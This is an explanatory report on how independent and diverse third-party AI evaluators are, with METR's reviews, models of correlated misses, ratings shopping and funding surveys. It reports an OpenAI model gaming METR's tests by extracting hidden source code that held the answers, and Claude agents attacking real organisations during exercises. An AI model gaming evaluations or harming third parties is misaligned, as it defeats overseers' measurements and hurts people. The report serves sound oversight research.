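# The diversity and independence of organisations that evaluate and red-team AI systems

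## What independence and diversity of AI evaluators mean

Developers of advanced AI systems and outside organisations both test these systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a network, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users. They also test whether a system's safeguards hold when people try to get round them. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI system or its developer's safety practices and is neither the developer nor its customer. The public sees little of how a model is built, so it learns about safety largely from these tests and from the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. The value of an outside test depends on the tester's ties to the developer and on whether other testers would have missed the same things.

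*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two activities that are both commonly called "testing". Evaluation measures or describes the properties of a system, or of the organisation behind it. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit checks a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, often using non-public evidence. Any of these may include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or behave harmfully so that its weaknesses can be found and fixed.

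### Who does the testing

The developer's own staff know the system best and can start testing it earliest. Before the general release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined human red-teaming with large-scale automated testing, and also had outside experts attack the defences. But in-house testers work for a company that wants to ship the product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work, or to sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

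Contracted firms supply skills or staff that the developer lacks. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this "supplementation". For example, an outside firm might design a specialist biosecurity test for the developer's internal use. The firm Irregular built cybersecurity exercises on which Anthropic tested its Claude models. When models attacked real organisations during four of those exercises, Anthropic engaged a different body, the non-profit METR, to investigate, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*.

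METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most capable systems, and publishes what it finds. Government institutes do similar technical work for the state. The British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a plan to start with automated tests, which take few resources. A worrying result would lead to a week or two of manual work, and a large jump in ability to several weeks of expert red-teaming, perhaps with trials of how much the model helps human users. A state body can also draw on intelligence about real threats to a degree that no charity or company can.

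Most academic groups evaluate models after release, on small budgets. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of a team from two Johannesburg universities that tested how well models read sentiment in African languages. The team used university hardware and some rented cloud machines, had volunteers label the data, and took no outside funding. Public red-teamers have even fewer resources. They test the public version of the product, sometimes for a bug bounty, a payment for each flaw they report. The developer does not choose them, which is a major advantage, but it can close their accounts or threaten to sue.

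### One review from start to finish

In a risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model to be informative, so Anthropic based its argument mainly on a survey of sixteen of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the dates of what followed.

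On 6 March Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement containing an internal review of the risk report, some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research, and the survey questions. The team could discuss these with Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it gave Anthropic two finished versions, one judging the risk report as it stood and one allowing for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic checked both for sensitive material and removed nothing. METR (2026) published both on 8 May and told readers to prefer the first, which was harsher.

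METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but thought the evidence Anthropic gave for it was inadequate. The key question in Anthropic's survey of sixteen people was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning any chance below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 40 per cent would give the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Five of the sixteen first chose a higher answer. Anthropic went back to those five and then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR agreed with the conclusion only because it had other evidence, including its own measurements and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a field of science.

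Besides removing secrets from the review, Anthropic could have vetoed it altogether, but did not. METR disclosed the veto and said that it wants to move to arrangements without one. The veto gives readers little reason to discount this particular review, because a critical text did appear, and because Anthropic had let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it was never published. When an evaluator may not even mention its work, outsiders cannot tell a blocked report from one that was never commissioned.

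### The parts of independence

Independence is an evaluator's freedom to choose its methods, reach its conclusions and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from others it depends on. Adan and colleagues define it similarly, and add that the evaluator must be able to run and repeat its tests and must last long enough as an institution to keep doing so. A developer can point out a factual error in a report without exerting undue influence.

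An evaluator's independence depends partly on its funding and its personal ties to AI companies. METR is funded by donations and takes no funding from AI companies, but it does use large amounts of free model access that they supply. An evaluator can refuse a company's money and still employ the company's former staff or hope to be hired by the company. METR turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction.

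An evaluator's independence also depends on its access to the system and its choice of methods. Most outside evaluators have black-box access, meaning they can send the model text and read its output. Some properties of a model are hard to detect this way, however free the evaluator is in other respects. Even an evaluator with good access may not be free to choose its methods. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a confirmatory assessment, the outside assessor checks the developer's own tests for accuracy and sound reasoning. In a robustness assessment, the assessor uses its own tests. Both are useful, but an assessor limited to confirmatory assessments will have trouble finding a danger that the developer didn't think to test for.

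The right to publish also varies, from free publication through redaction to a veto. Redaction can remove important findings. METR later investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk did not reach the public version.

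An evaluator's ability to continue its work is the easiest part of independence to overlook. An evaluator that hopes to get access to a company's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one, even if no contract says that access depends on the findings. Brundage and colleagues raise a related concern, that a company free to pick a new auditor each time can shop around for a lenient one, so they propose standard terms of engagement.

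An evaluator can have some of these parts of independence and lack others. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had its own funding, its own suite of software tasks, a version of the model with the guardrails off, and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. But it did not have an unrestricted right to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone, and METR thought it reasonable for a company to check for leaked secrets. It also told readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

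The same evaluation shows how much a result can depend on the evaluator's freedom of interpretation. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol often completed tasks by exploiting flaws in the test environment, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours with an enormous margin of error. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. An evaluator under pressure to report a high or low figure could have chosen one of these without falsifying anything.

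An evaluator that refuses restrictive terms can publish freely, but it has access to little. METR got access to the unguarded model and its raw reasoning by signing a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time, partly because developers may use some of their most dangerous systems only internally. If they are right, evaluators will find it harder to choose between access and freedom to publish.

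### Who designs the test and who controls the resources

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority over an evaluation. Design authority is the power to decide what an evaluation tests and how. Its upper level is setting the rules (what counts as harm, how to score an answer), and its lower level is contributing tasks, data or languages within rules that somebody else has set. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the evaluation needs.

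One example is Kenya's AI Safety Institute, which joined an international test of AI agents in 2025. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, and were credited as co-authors. The leads of the exercise ran the models and supplied the scoring tools. Kenya therefore had a share in the design, at the lower level, but no documented control of the resources. Nothing in the public record suggests that the Kenyan team could have rerun the test if it had doubted a result.

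The two kinds of authority combine to give four positions. An evaluator is in an "extractive collaboration", as Kenya is in the framework, if it supplies labour or data to a test that others design and run. It is in "dependent innovation" if it designs its own test but runs it on borrowed resources. It has "constrained independence" if it controls the design and at least part of the resources, and is limited mainly by its budget. It is in "execution without design" if it runs tests that others wrote. In the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, design authority alone never brought more than partial independence, though they concede that this result follows partly from their definitions.

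METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol falls between the second and third positions, because METR used its own tasks and money but OpenAI could have switched off the model.

In the framework, Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as a resource that the evaluator holds, because the donor cannot withdraw it during the funded period, whereas they count free credits from an AI company as only partly held. This rule is sensible for a single project, but over ten years it overstates how secure the grant is, since a donor can force an evaluator to close by declining to renew, just as a developer can by cutting off access.

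### Diversity is neither number nor independence

Organisational diversity is how far evaluators differ in funding, expertise, methods, location and staff. It matters because similar evaluators tend to overlook the same flaws (correlated misses). If two evaluators share training, tools and assumptions, the second will find little that the first missed. The Frontier Model Forum and the AI Security Institute both argue that it helps to evaluate a system using several approaches. Neither measures how much difference this makes, and the Forum notes that results are hard to compare when assessors all structure their tests differently.

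A simple count of evaluators can mislead when one of them does nearly all the work. Concentration corrects for this by measuring the degree to which a few evaluators or funders account for most of the work or money. Economists often calculate it by squaring each participant's share and adding up the squares. Dividing one by that total gives an "effective number" of participants. Ten evaluators that each do a tenth of the work have an effective number of ten. If one does 91 per cent and the other nine do 1 per cent each, the effective number is about 1.2. The same calculation works for funders and can give a quite different result.

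Ten evaluators with the same funder lack diversity of funding, even if they differ widely in method and staff and divide the work evenly. All ten may leave untested the risks that do not interest the funder, and all could close if it withdrew its support. They may still be independent of AI developers if the funder has no stake in AI, but if the funder is itself a developer, their lack of independence is a worse problem than concentration. Real funding arrangements are more complicated. METR lists many donors, including the AI Security Institute, which is also an evaluator, so the two organisations' budgets are not wholly separate even though their missions differ.

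Two evaluators with different funders can be fully independent of each other and still use the same test suite. Repeating the test is useful because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, replication can reveal coding errors, biased scoring and results that change with small changes of wording. But it can't reveal what the suite leaves out. If the suite tests for biological weapons risk with questions about pathogens, both evaluators may accurately measure knowledge of general microbiology and learn nothing about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Their agreement would still look like confirmation. The international network of safety institutes ran a similar risk in a 2025 multilingual test. Singapore ran the models for all ten languages on its own platform and built the annotation guide and the metrics calculator, so a mistake in the calculator could have affected every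 language.

The last case is one firm with a demographically varied team. Its staff may well notice things that a uniform team would not. For example, a native speaker of Kiswahili can catch a harmful answer in that language that a tester who reads only English would miss. Experiments can test whether such teams do find more. But this variety is within one organisation, which still counts as one evaluator, with one contract, one manager who decides what goes into the report, and one client who may be able to block it. Hiring more widely changes none of these, and it does not make the firm less independent either.

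### What the evidence has to settle

The remaining questions are whether funding arrangements and mergers reduce the number of evaluators or their independence, and whether a more varied group of evaluators would find more flaws, or judge them better, than a group of similar ones.

Part of the first question can be answered by counting. Surveys can establish who does the testing and who pays for it, and deal records can show when two evaluators merged, but neither can show whether findings changed afterwards. Contracts and disclosures, where they exist, are better evidence of that. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored twenty evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they described various aspects of the work. The item on how developers chose and paid the evaluators had the lowest average, 0.15, and seventeen of the twenty reports gave no information on it. Older industries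 such as financial auditing have a much longer record of what happens when a company picks and pays its own examiner, but using that record as evidence about AI requires an argument that the cases are similar enough.

The second question requires comparisons. Researchers can use a mathematical model to calculate when another evaluator would help, but they need observations to know how much its mistakes overlap with those of the others. Incidents and repeated tests of the same system provide real cases in which one evaluator caught something another had missed. These cases are not a random sample, and the evaluators often had different access and amounts of time, so it is hard to attribute the difference in results to a difference in outlook. Experiments can keep access and time the same and vary only who tests or who judges. But even a well-controlled experiment on individual testers leaves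 out the contracts, budgets and vetoes that make an organisation different from a group of individuals.

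## Theoretical models of adding evaluators

If one evaluator finds half of the flaws in an AI system, a second, equally good evaluator will find half of the rest only if every flaw is equally hard to find. Together they would then find 75 per cent. Engineers who built flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems faced the same problem in the 1980s, and the mathematics they developed for it applies to evaluators with little change.

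### Why similar evaluators miss the same flaws

Engineers wanted to have several teams write the same program separately and then run all the versions at once, hoping they would seldom fail together. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that the versions tend to fail together even if the teams never speak to one another. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Landing in wind shear, for example, is harder than level flight. When one version fails, the input was probably hard, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

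In an example from Eckhardt and Lee, two coins each have a 40 per cent chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60 per cent chance under another. If both coins are tossed under the same condition, and the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied this reasoning to people looking for faults in a single program, which is close to what evaluators do. If one kind of evaluator misses a particular flaw with probability *m*, two evaluators of that kind working separately both miss it with probability *m*². The value of *m* differs from flaw to flaw, and the average of *m*² over all flaws equals the square of the average *m*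 plus the variance of *m*. Simply squaring the average *m* leaves out the variance, so it understates the chance that both evaluators miss a flaw unless all flaws are equally hard to find.

Suppose half of a system's flaws appear in ordinary conversation and half appear only when the system works as an agent with tools. An evaluator that specialises in conversation finds each conversational flaw with probability 0.9 and each agentic flaw with probability 0.1. On average, it finds 50 per cent of all flaws (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1).

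If a second evaluator has the same strengths as the first, both miss a conversational flaw with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and an agentic flaw with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The average is 0.41, so together they find 59 per cent of flaws. (The variance of *m* is 0.16, and adding it to the squared mean, 0.25, gives the same 0.41.) If each evaluator instead had a 0.5 chance of missing each flaw, and the misses were independent, both would miss 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of flaws and together they would find 75 per cent.

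If the second evaluator specialises in agents and has exactly the opposite strengths, the chance that both miss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for a conversational flaw and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for an agentic one, so together they find 91 per cent of flaws. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to such cases by replacing the variance with a covariance, which measures how far the two evaluators find the same flaws hard to find. When the covariance is negative, as it is here (−0.16), the pair finds more flaws than it would if their misses were independent.

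Each extra evaluator of the same kind finds fewer new flaws. Three conversational specialists find 63.5 per cent of the flaws, and five find about 70 per cent. It would take seventeen to beat the 91 per cent that a group with one specialist of each kind can find.

The second evaluator need not be very good, either. Suppose it found a fifth of the agentic flaws and none of the conversational ones, which is only 10 per cent of all flaws. Adding it to the conversational specialist would still bring the total to 59 per cent, the same as adding a second conversational specialist. An even weaker newcomer would add less than the second specialist. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) makes this point about programming methods. A method can be very different from the best one and still be so poor that pairing the two is no better than using the best method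 twice.

These figures assume that evaluators with the same strengths at least search separately. If they share a test suite, the total may stay at 50 per cent.

Overlap also distorts estimates of how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and testers can do the same with flaws. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and two conversational specialists each find 50, with 41 in common. The standard estimate of the total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together the two have found 59, so only about two flaws seem to remain, when there are 41. The estimate is too low because both evaluators are bad at finding the same kinds of flaws, which makes their reports overlap more.

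### How much real testers overlap

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues had data from an experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters trained some computer science students to check code by reading it and others to test it by running it. They then gave the students two programs, each with eight known faults. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

In one program, two checkers would miss 25 per cent of the faults on average and two testers 33 per cent, but one of each would miss only 18 per cent. The mixed pair would have missed 22 per cent if their misses had been independent, so the two methods complemented each other. For example, 94 per cent of testers missed one fault that only 15 per cent of checkers missed. In the other program, checkers and testers tended to miss the same faults slightly more often than chance would suggest, but the mixed pair still did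 best, missing 20 per cent compared with 23.5 per cent for two checkers and 28 per cent for two testers. Combining different kinds of evaluator can therefore be worthwhile even when their misses overlap somewhat, provided that they overlap less than those of two evaluators of the same kind.

These were students looking for planted faults, and every fault counted equally. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method which finds many small faults may do little for reliability, and they show that the same mathematics works if each fault is weighted by the failures it causes. For an AI system, one route to a working pathogen should count for more than a hundred rude replies. Two evaluators that find different minor flaws may still both miss the worst ones.

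In a larger experiment in the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people write 27 versions of one program and ran each version on a million test cases. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three versions that voted on the answer were still ten times as reliable on average as single versions, but some groups were less reliable than some single versions.

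Programs written by AI agents also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 48 programs that agents had written using various models, agent software and programming languages. Across a million test cases, there were 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Much red-teaming is now automated, so two evaluators that use agents built on different models may be less different than they look. But an experiment on writing programs can't show how often their red-teaming would miss the same problems.

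The way people combine evaluators' reports also matters. The 91 per cent figure counts a flaw as found if either evaluator reports it. In Eckhardt and Lee's model the programs vote instead, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on any input that more than half of the teams would get wrong. Suppose that a regulator acts only on flaws that at least two of three conversational specialists report. The probability that two or more of them will catch a given agentic flaw is 2.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for one specialist alone. Over all flaws, the three will catch 50 per cent, the same as one specialist alone. Voting does reduce false alarms, which the detection model leaves out. But if a tester can reproduce a dangerous failure on demand, it makes no sense to dismiss it because two others didn't find it.

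### Does diversity trump ability?

The best-known argument for preferring varied groups to groups of top performers comes from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their simulated problem solvers were simple search rules that looked for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each solver had a list of three jumps, such as 1, 4 and 11 places forward. It moved whenever a jump led to a higher value and stopped when none did. The next solver then took over from that point, and the search ended when no solver in the group could find a higher value.

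When solvers could jump up to 12 places, the ten individually best solvers reached an average value of 92.6 out of 100 as a group, while ten random solvers reached 94.5. The best solvers had similar lists of jumps, so they got stuck in the same places. With jumps of up to 20 places, the gap was wider, with the best solvers reaching 93.5 and the random solvers 96.1. The gap shrank when the groups had twenty members.

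Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on four assumptions:

- No solver ever moves to a worse solution.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever the search gets stuck short of the best solution, some solver in the population can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page's theorem compares two groups of the same size from this population. One contains the best few solvers from a large random draw that allows repeats, and the other is simply drawn at random. If the numbers are large enough, the random group will beat the best group. This happens because the best group ends up consisting of copies of the single best solver, which sometimes gets stuck, while the random group ends up containing every type. Hong and Page note that the copies are identical only in the simple version of the theorem that they prove,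 and are merely similar in a more general version.

Abigail Thompson (2014) argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The correction is to assume that no two solutions have the same value, because otherwise a solver can keep moving between equally good solutions without improving. To show that the corrected theorem is trivial, Thompson imagined choosing solvers from six types by rolling a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six types. Ten thousand rolls will include at least fifty copies of the best type, so the "best fifty" solvers are all identical. Since copies add nothing, the theorem compares all the types working together with one solver working alone, and its assumptions already guarantee that all the types together will succeed. This is quite different from an employer choosing fifty people from a pile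 of applications.

Thompson also reran the simulation and found that groups chosen for maximum diversity, on Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson concluded that randomness explained the original result. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defended the original interpretation and argued that researchers need a clearer idea of how to measure diversity. Hong and Page's measure treats the lists 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different, although they contain the same three jumps, so a group can score highly without being usefully varied. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejected most of Thompson's criticisms but thought the point about randomness was valuable.

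Neither reply makes the theorem a good guide to choosing evaluators. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) replicated the models and found that they give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability, though diversity may sometimes do so. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) sets out a rival theorem in which ability trumps diversity. Ability also had little chance to matter in the simulation, because the solvers were so close in skill. In a typical run the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, whereas a real evaluator may be useless at a task that another does well.

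One observation in Hong and Page's paper withstands these objections and doesn't depend on a theorem. A group gets stuck only where every member gets stuck, so a group of evaluators misses only the flaws that all of them miss. Ranking evaluators on a single test and hiring from the top can therefore be a mistake, because the top scorers may all be good at the same thing. The conversational specialists, for example, would take all the top places in a ranking based on conversational flaws.

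The rest of Hong and Page's model applies poorly to AI evaluation. In their simulation, every solver can immediately tell whether a new solution is better and passes its progress to the next solver without loss. Evaluators disagree about what counts as a flaw, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from sharing their findings with one another. Hong and Page also claim a benefit only for differences in how people solve problems, which they distinguish from differences in background, so their theorem can't show whether hiring testers from more countries would help.

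### When the developer chooses what to publish

A developer that commissions five evaluations may be free to publish only one. Ratings shopping means obtaining several assessments and using or publishing only the favourable ones. The term comes from credit rating, where the company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate it.

The economists Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) asked why inflated credit ratings had become a problem when issuers had been paying for their ratings since the 1970s. They argued that financial assets had become more complex. In their model, every agency honestly reports an unbiased estimate. If an asset is simple, the estimates are nearly the same and the issuer gains nothing by shopping around. If it is complex, the estimates differ more, and the issuer can publish the highest. Adding agencies then makes the published ratings more biased, because the issuer has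 more estimates to pick from.

If each evaluator's score equals the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the higher of two scores has a bias of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, so the bias is half the expected gap. The difference between the scores has standard deviation √2 × σ, which makes the expected gap 2σ/√π.

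With three scores, the distance from lowest to highest is half the sum of the three pairwise gaps, so its expected size is 3σ/√π. By symmetry, the highest score is on average half that distance above the true value, or about 0.85σ. For five scores, numerical integration gives about 1.16σ. If σ is five points on a hundred-point safety scale, a developer that commissions five honest evaluations and publishes the best will overstate its system's safety by nearly six points on average.

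Publishing all five scores would remove the bias, and their average would have a standard error of 0.45σ. A reader who sees one score but knows that the developer commissioned five can also correct for the bias by subtracting 1.16σ. The corrected score is less noisy than a single evaluation, though noisier than the average of all five. A reader who doesn't know how many evaluations there were can't make this correction, which is why it was useful that Anthropic let METR say publicly that its review was under way.

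Differences in scoring rules can matter even more than noise, as METR's three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A developer that could choose among evaluators with different rules could pick the figure that suited it.

Selection can also happen over time, with only one evaluator. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of AI developers, customers, funders and a regulator over forty rounds. The published score on each benchmark is the highest noisy measurement so far, a rule chosen to imitate how developers report results. By the formula above, forty measurements of an unchanged model would put its published score about 2.2σ too high. Because the simulation has a single evaluator, it can't show what competition between evaluators would do, and its designers regard it as a source of hypotheses.

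In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, the agencies are honest. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) instead allows agencies to inflate their ratings to win business. Some investors in the model take ratings at face value, and an agency suffers if its inflated rating is discovered. In the model, competition can make the market less efficient than a monopoly would, because an issuer that dislikes one rating can try another agency. Agencies are also more tempted to inflate ratings when more investors are trusting.

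Competition can weaken evaluators' honesty. Suppose that an evaluator can win a contract by softening its report, but has a one-in-five chance of being found out and losing all its future work. If it has no rivals and expects ten more contracts of the same value, softening the report would lose it two contracts on average to gain one, so it stays honest. If it shares those ten contracts equally with two rivals, it would lose only two-thirds of a contract on average, so it gains by softening the report. The result would be different if the customers were insurers or government buyers who wanted strict evaluations, because a strict evaluator would then win work from a lax one.

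### What extra evaluators cost

So far each new evaluator has brought its own time and money. If the budget is fixed, each gets less. Suppose that doubling an evaluator's effort is as good as hiring a second one with the same strengths. Two conversational specialists sharing the budget then find 50 per cent of the flaws between them, the same as one specialist with the whole budget. A conversational specialist and an agentic one sharing it find 70 per cent. Every evaluator also has to negotiate access and learn the system before it starts. The mixed pair still finds more flaws than a single evaluator if, after this set-up, each can do more than about 29 per cent of the testing that the single evaluator could have done.

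That calculation assumes that effort can be divided among teams, but some evaluation work can't be. If a model needs several weeks of expert red-teaming, five teams with a few days each might all stop before reaching the difficult part.

Similar evaluators also duplicate much of their work. In the first example, each conversational specialist finds 82 per cent of what the other finds, compared with 18 per cent for the specialists with opposite strengths. Duplication has some value, because a finding is harder to dismiss when a second team reproduces it. Evaluators could avoid duplication by sharing plans in advance, but they may then come to share assumptions too. Boeing faced a similar choice with its 777 aircraft. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, it decided against separately written software partly because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication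 between software and system engineers that helps to catch mistakes in the requirements.

Each additional evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets, a version of the model without its safeguards, or a working method for getting round them. If each of five evaluators independently has a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak is 9.6 per cent. This risk grows almost in proportion to the number of evaluators, while the benefit of adding similar ones diminishes. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to limit deep access to a few evaluators, but could also use that reason as an excuse to avoid criticism.

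### When another evaluator makes things worse

Whether an extra evaluator improves what the public knows depends on who chooses it, whether all findings are published, and how often it misses the same flaws as the others. The detection example shows that adding an evaluator can either raise or lower the chance that the public learns of a single flaw. With one evaluator and guaranteed publication, that chance is 50 per cent. If the developer hires two evaluators and must publish both reports, the public learns of the flaw when either evaluator finds it. If the developer may publish only the cleaner report, the public learns of the flaw only when both find it.

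| Second evaluator | Both reports published | Only the cleaner report published |
|---|---|---|
| Same strengths as the first | 59% | 41% |
| All flaws equally hard, misses independent | 75% | 25% |
| Opposite strengths | 91% | 9% |

The pair of evaluators that is best at finding flaws is also the easiest for a developer to abuse by publishing only the more favourable report, since one of the two will nearly always have missed what the other found. Similarly, the bias from publishing only the best of several noisy scores shrinks as evaluators' errors become more correlated, and disappears if they all make the same error. The developer still reads both reports and learns of 91 per cent of the flaws, so it may fix more of them even while the public hears of fewer, but outsiders have to rely on its own account of what it fixed.

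The choice of evaluator matters even if every report is published. A developer that suspects its system misbehaves when acting as an agent can hire the conversational specialist, which has a 10 per cent chance of finding any such flaw. If a regulator picked one of the two specialists at random, the chance would be 50 per cent. If a rule made developers hire more evaluators, and more varied ones, but still let them choose the evaluators and withhold reports, the public could be worse informed than with a single evaluator that had a guaranteed right to publish.

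## Surveys of who evaluates AI systems and who funds them

The calculations so far assume that a developer or regulator can always find another evaluator. Researchers have only recently begun to survey how many evaluators there are, how much of the testing they do and who pays them. Each survey covers a different part of the field, so nobody can simply add the results together.

### Evaluations in system cards

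*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, is the broadest attempt to link evaluations to funders. It traces every evaluation mentioned in 75 public system cards to an evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal. The remaining 166 or so average a little over two per system card. The same outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

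An evaluator that works with several developers depends less on any one of them and can compare their models. But it probably uses similar methods each time, so flaws it tends to miss may go unnoticed across much of the industry.

The 68 per cent is a share of evaluations, not of effort, so an automated quiz that runs overnight counts the same as a month of expert red-teaming. The figure also depends on what developers choose to put in a system card. They may leave out internal tests, which would make the true internal share higher. They may also leave out outsiders' work, or mention it without naming who did it. Google DeepMind often refers to third-party testing of its models but, according to Brundage and colleagues, does not identify the testers, so outsiders can't trace their funding.

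A system card is also a poor source for detecting ratings shopping, because if a developer commissioned three evaluations and mentioned only one, the mapping would include only that one.

### How many organisations there are

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described the specialist field as "a handful" of non-profits and government-backed institutes, with perhaps a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The British AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had far less.

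The British institute therefore had more technical staff than METR and Apollo Research had staff of any kind. If "a few hundred" is right, the British government employed a large part of the world's specialists, and a change in its policy could shrink the field more than the closure of either non-profit. The estimates come from public information. Several of the people who made them work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, so they know the field well but also have an interest in its growth.

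Andrew Freedman gave a larger estimate in September 2026, of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Freedman is the chief executive of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes legislation for independent verification organisations, which a state would license or designate to check AI systems.

The two estimates are compatible if Freedman was counting more kinds of organisation. Brundage and colleagues themselves name well over a handful. The AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluators set up in December 2025 to agree on shared standards, had eight founding members, including METR, the research organisation RAND and a group at Princeton University. Outside the forum, Brundage and colleagues name Apollo Research and Irregular, and also FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which test how well a system's safeguards withstand attack. These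 thirteen organisations and the ten members of the international network of government institutes make 23. Adding university groups and ordinary security firms that take on AI work would easily bring the total to a few dozen. "A handful" better describes the organisations with a sizeable staff dedicated to the safety of the most capable models.

The choice is narrower still for any particular risk, because evaluators specialise. SecureBio tests models' biological abilities, Apollo Research concentrates on deception, and Transluce examines models' internal workings. This kind of variety helped in the detection model, but a developer or regulator that wants a second opinion on biological risk can't get it from a specialist in deception. A field of a few dozen organisations may have only two or three that could properly check one another's work on a given risk.

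The field is also geographically narrow. All eight founders of the forum are in the United States or Britain. Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before release, though they may have missed work not published in English.

The field is small, so evaluators and developers often know one another. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. A rule that excluded everyone with a past tie to an AI company might leave too few competent evaluators, at least until universities and other industries had trained more.

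### Where the money comes from

Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators as funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier AI companies. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that evaluators draw on the same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders, and that their funding is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

The comparison with chance is needed because some concentration will arise by luck. If twenty evaluators each picked one of twenty funders at random, about seven funders would on average have no evaluators, and a few would have several each. More concentration than this suggests another cause. For example, only a few foundations may be interested in AI safety, or a grant from one funder may encourage others to back the same organisation. However, a statistically significant difference can be small, and it can't show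 whether any funder has influenced a result.

The paper could map only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. Staufer and colleagues found almost no information on payment in evaluation reports, so a large part of the funding may be undisclosed. Charitable foundations often publish lists of their grants, but contracts between developers and private firms are usually confidential. A map of disclosed funding could therefore make philanthropy look more important than it is.

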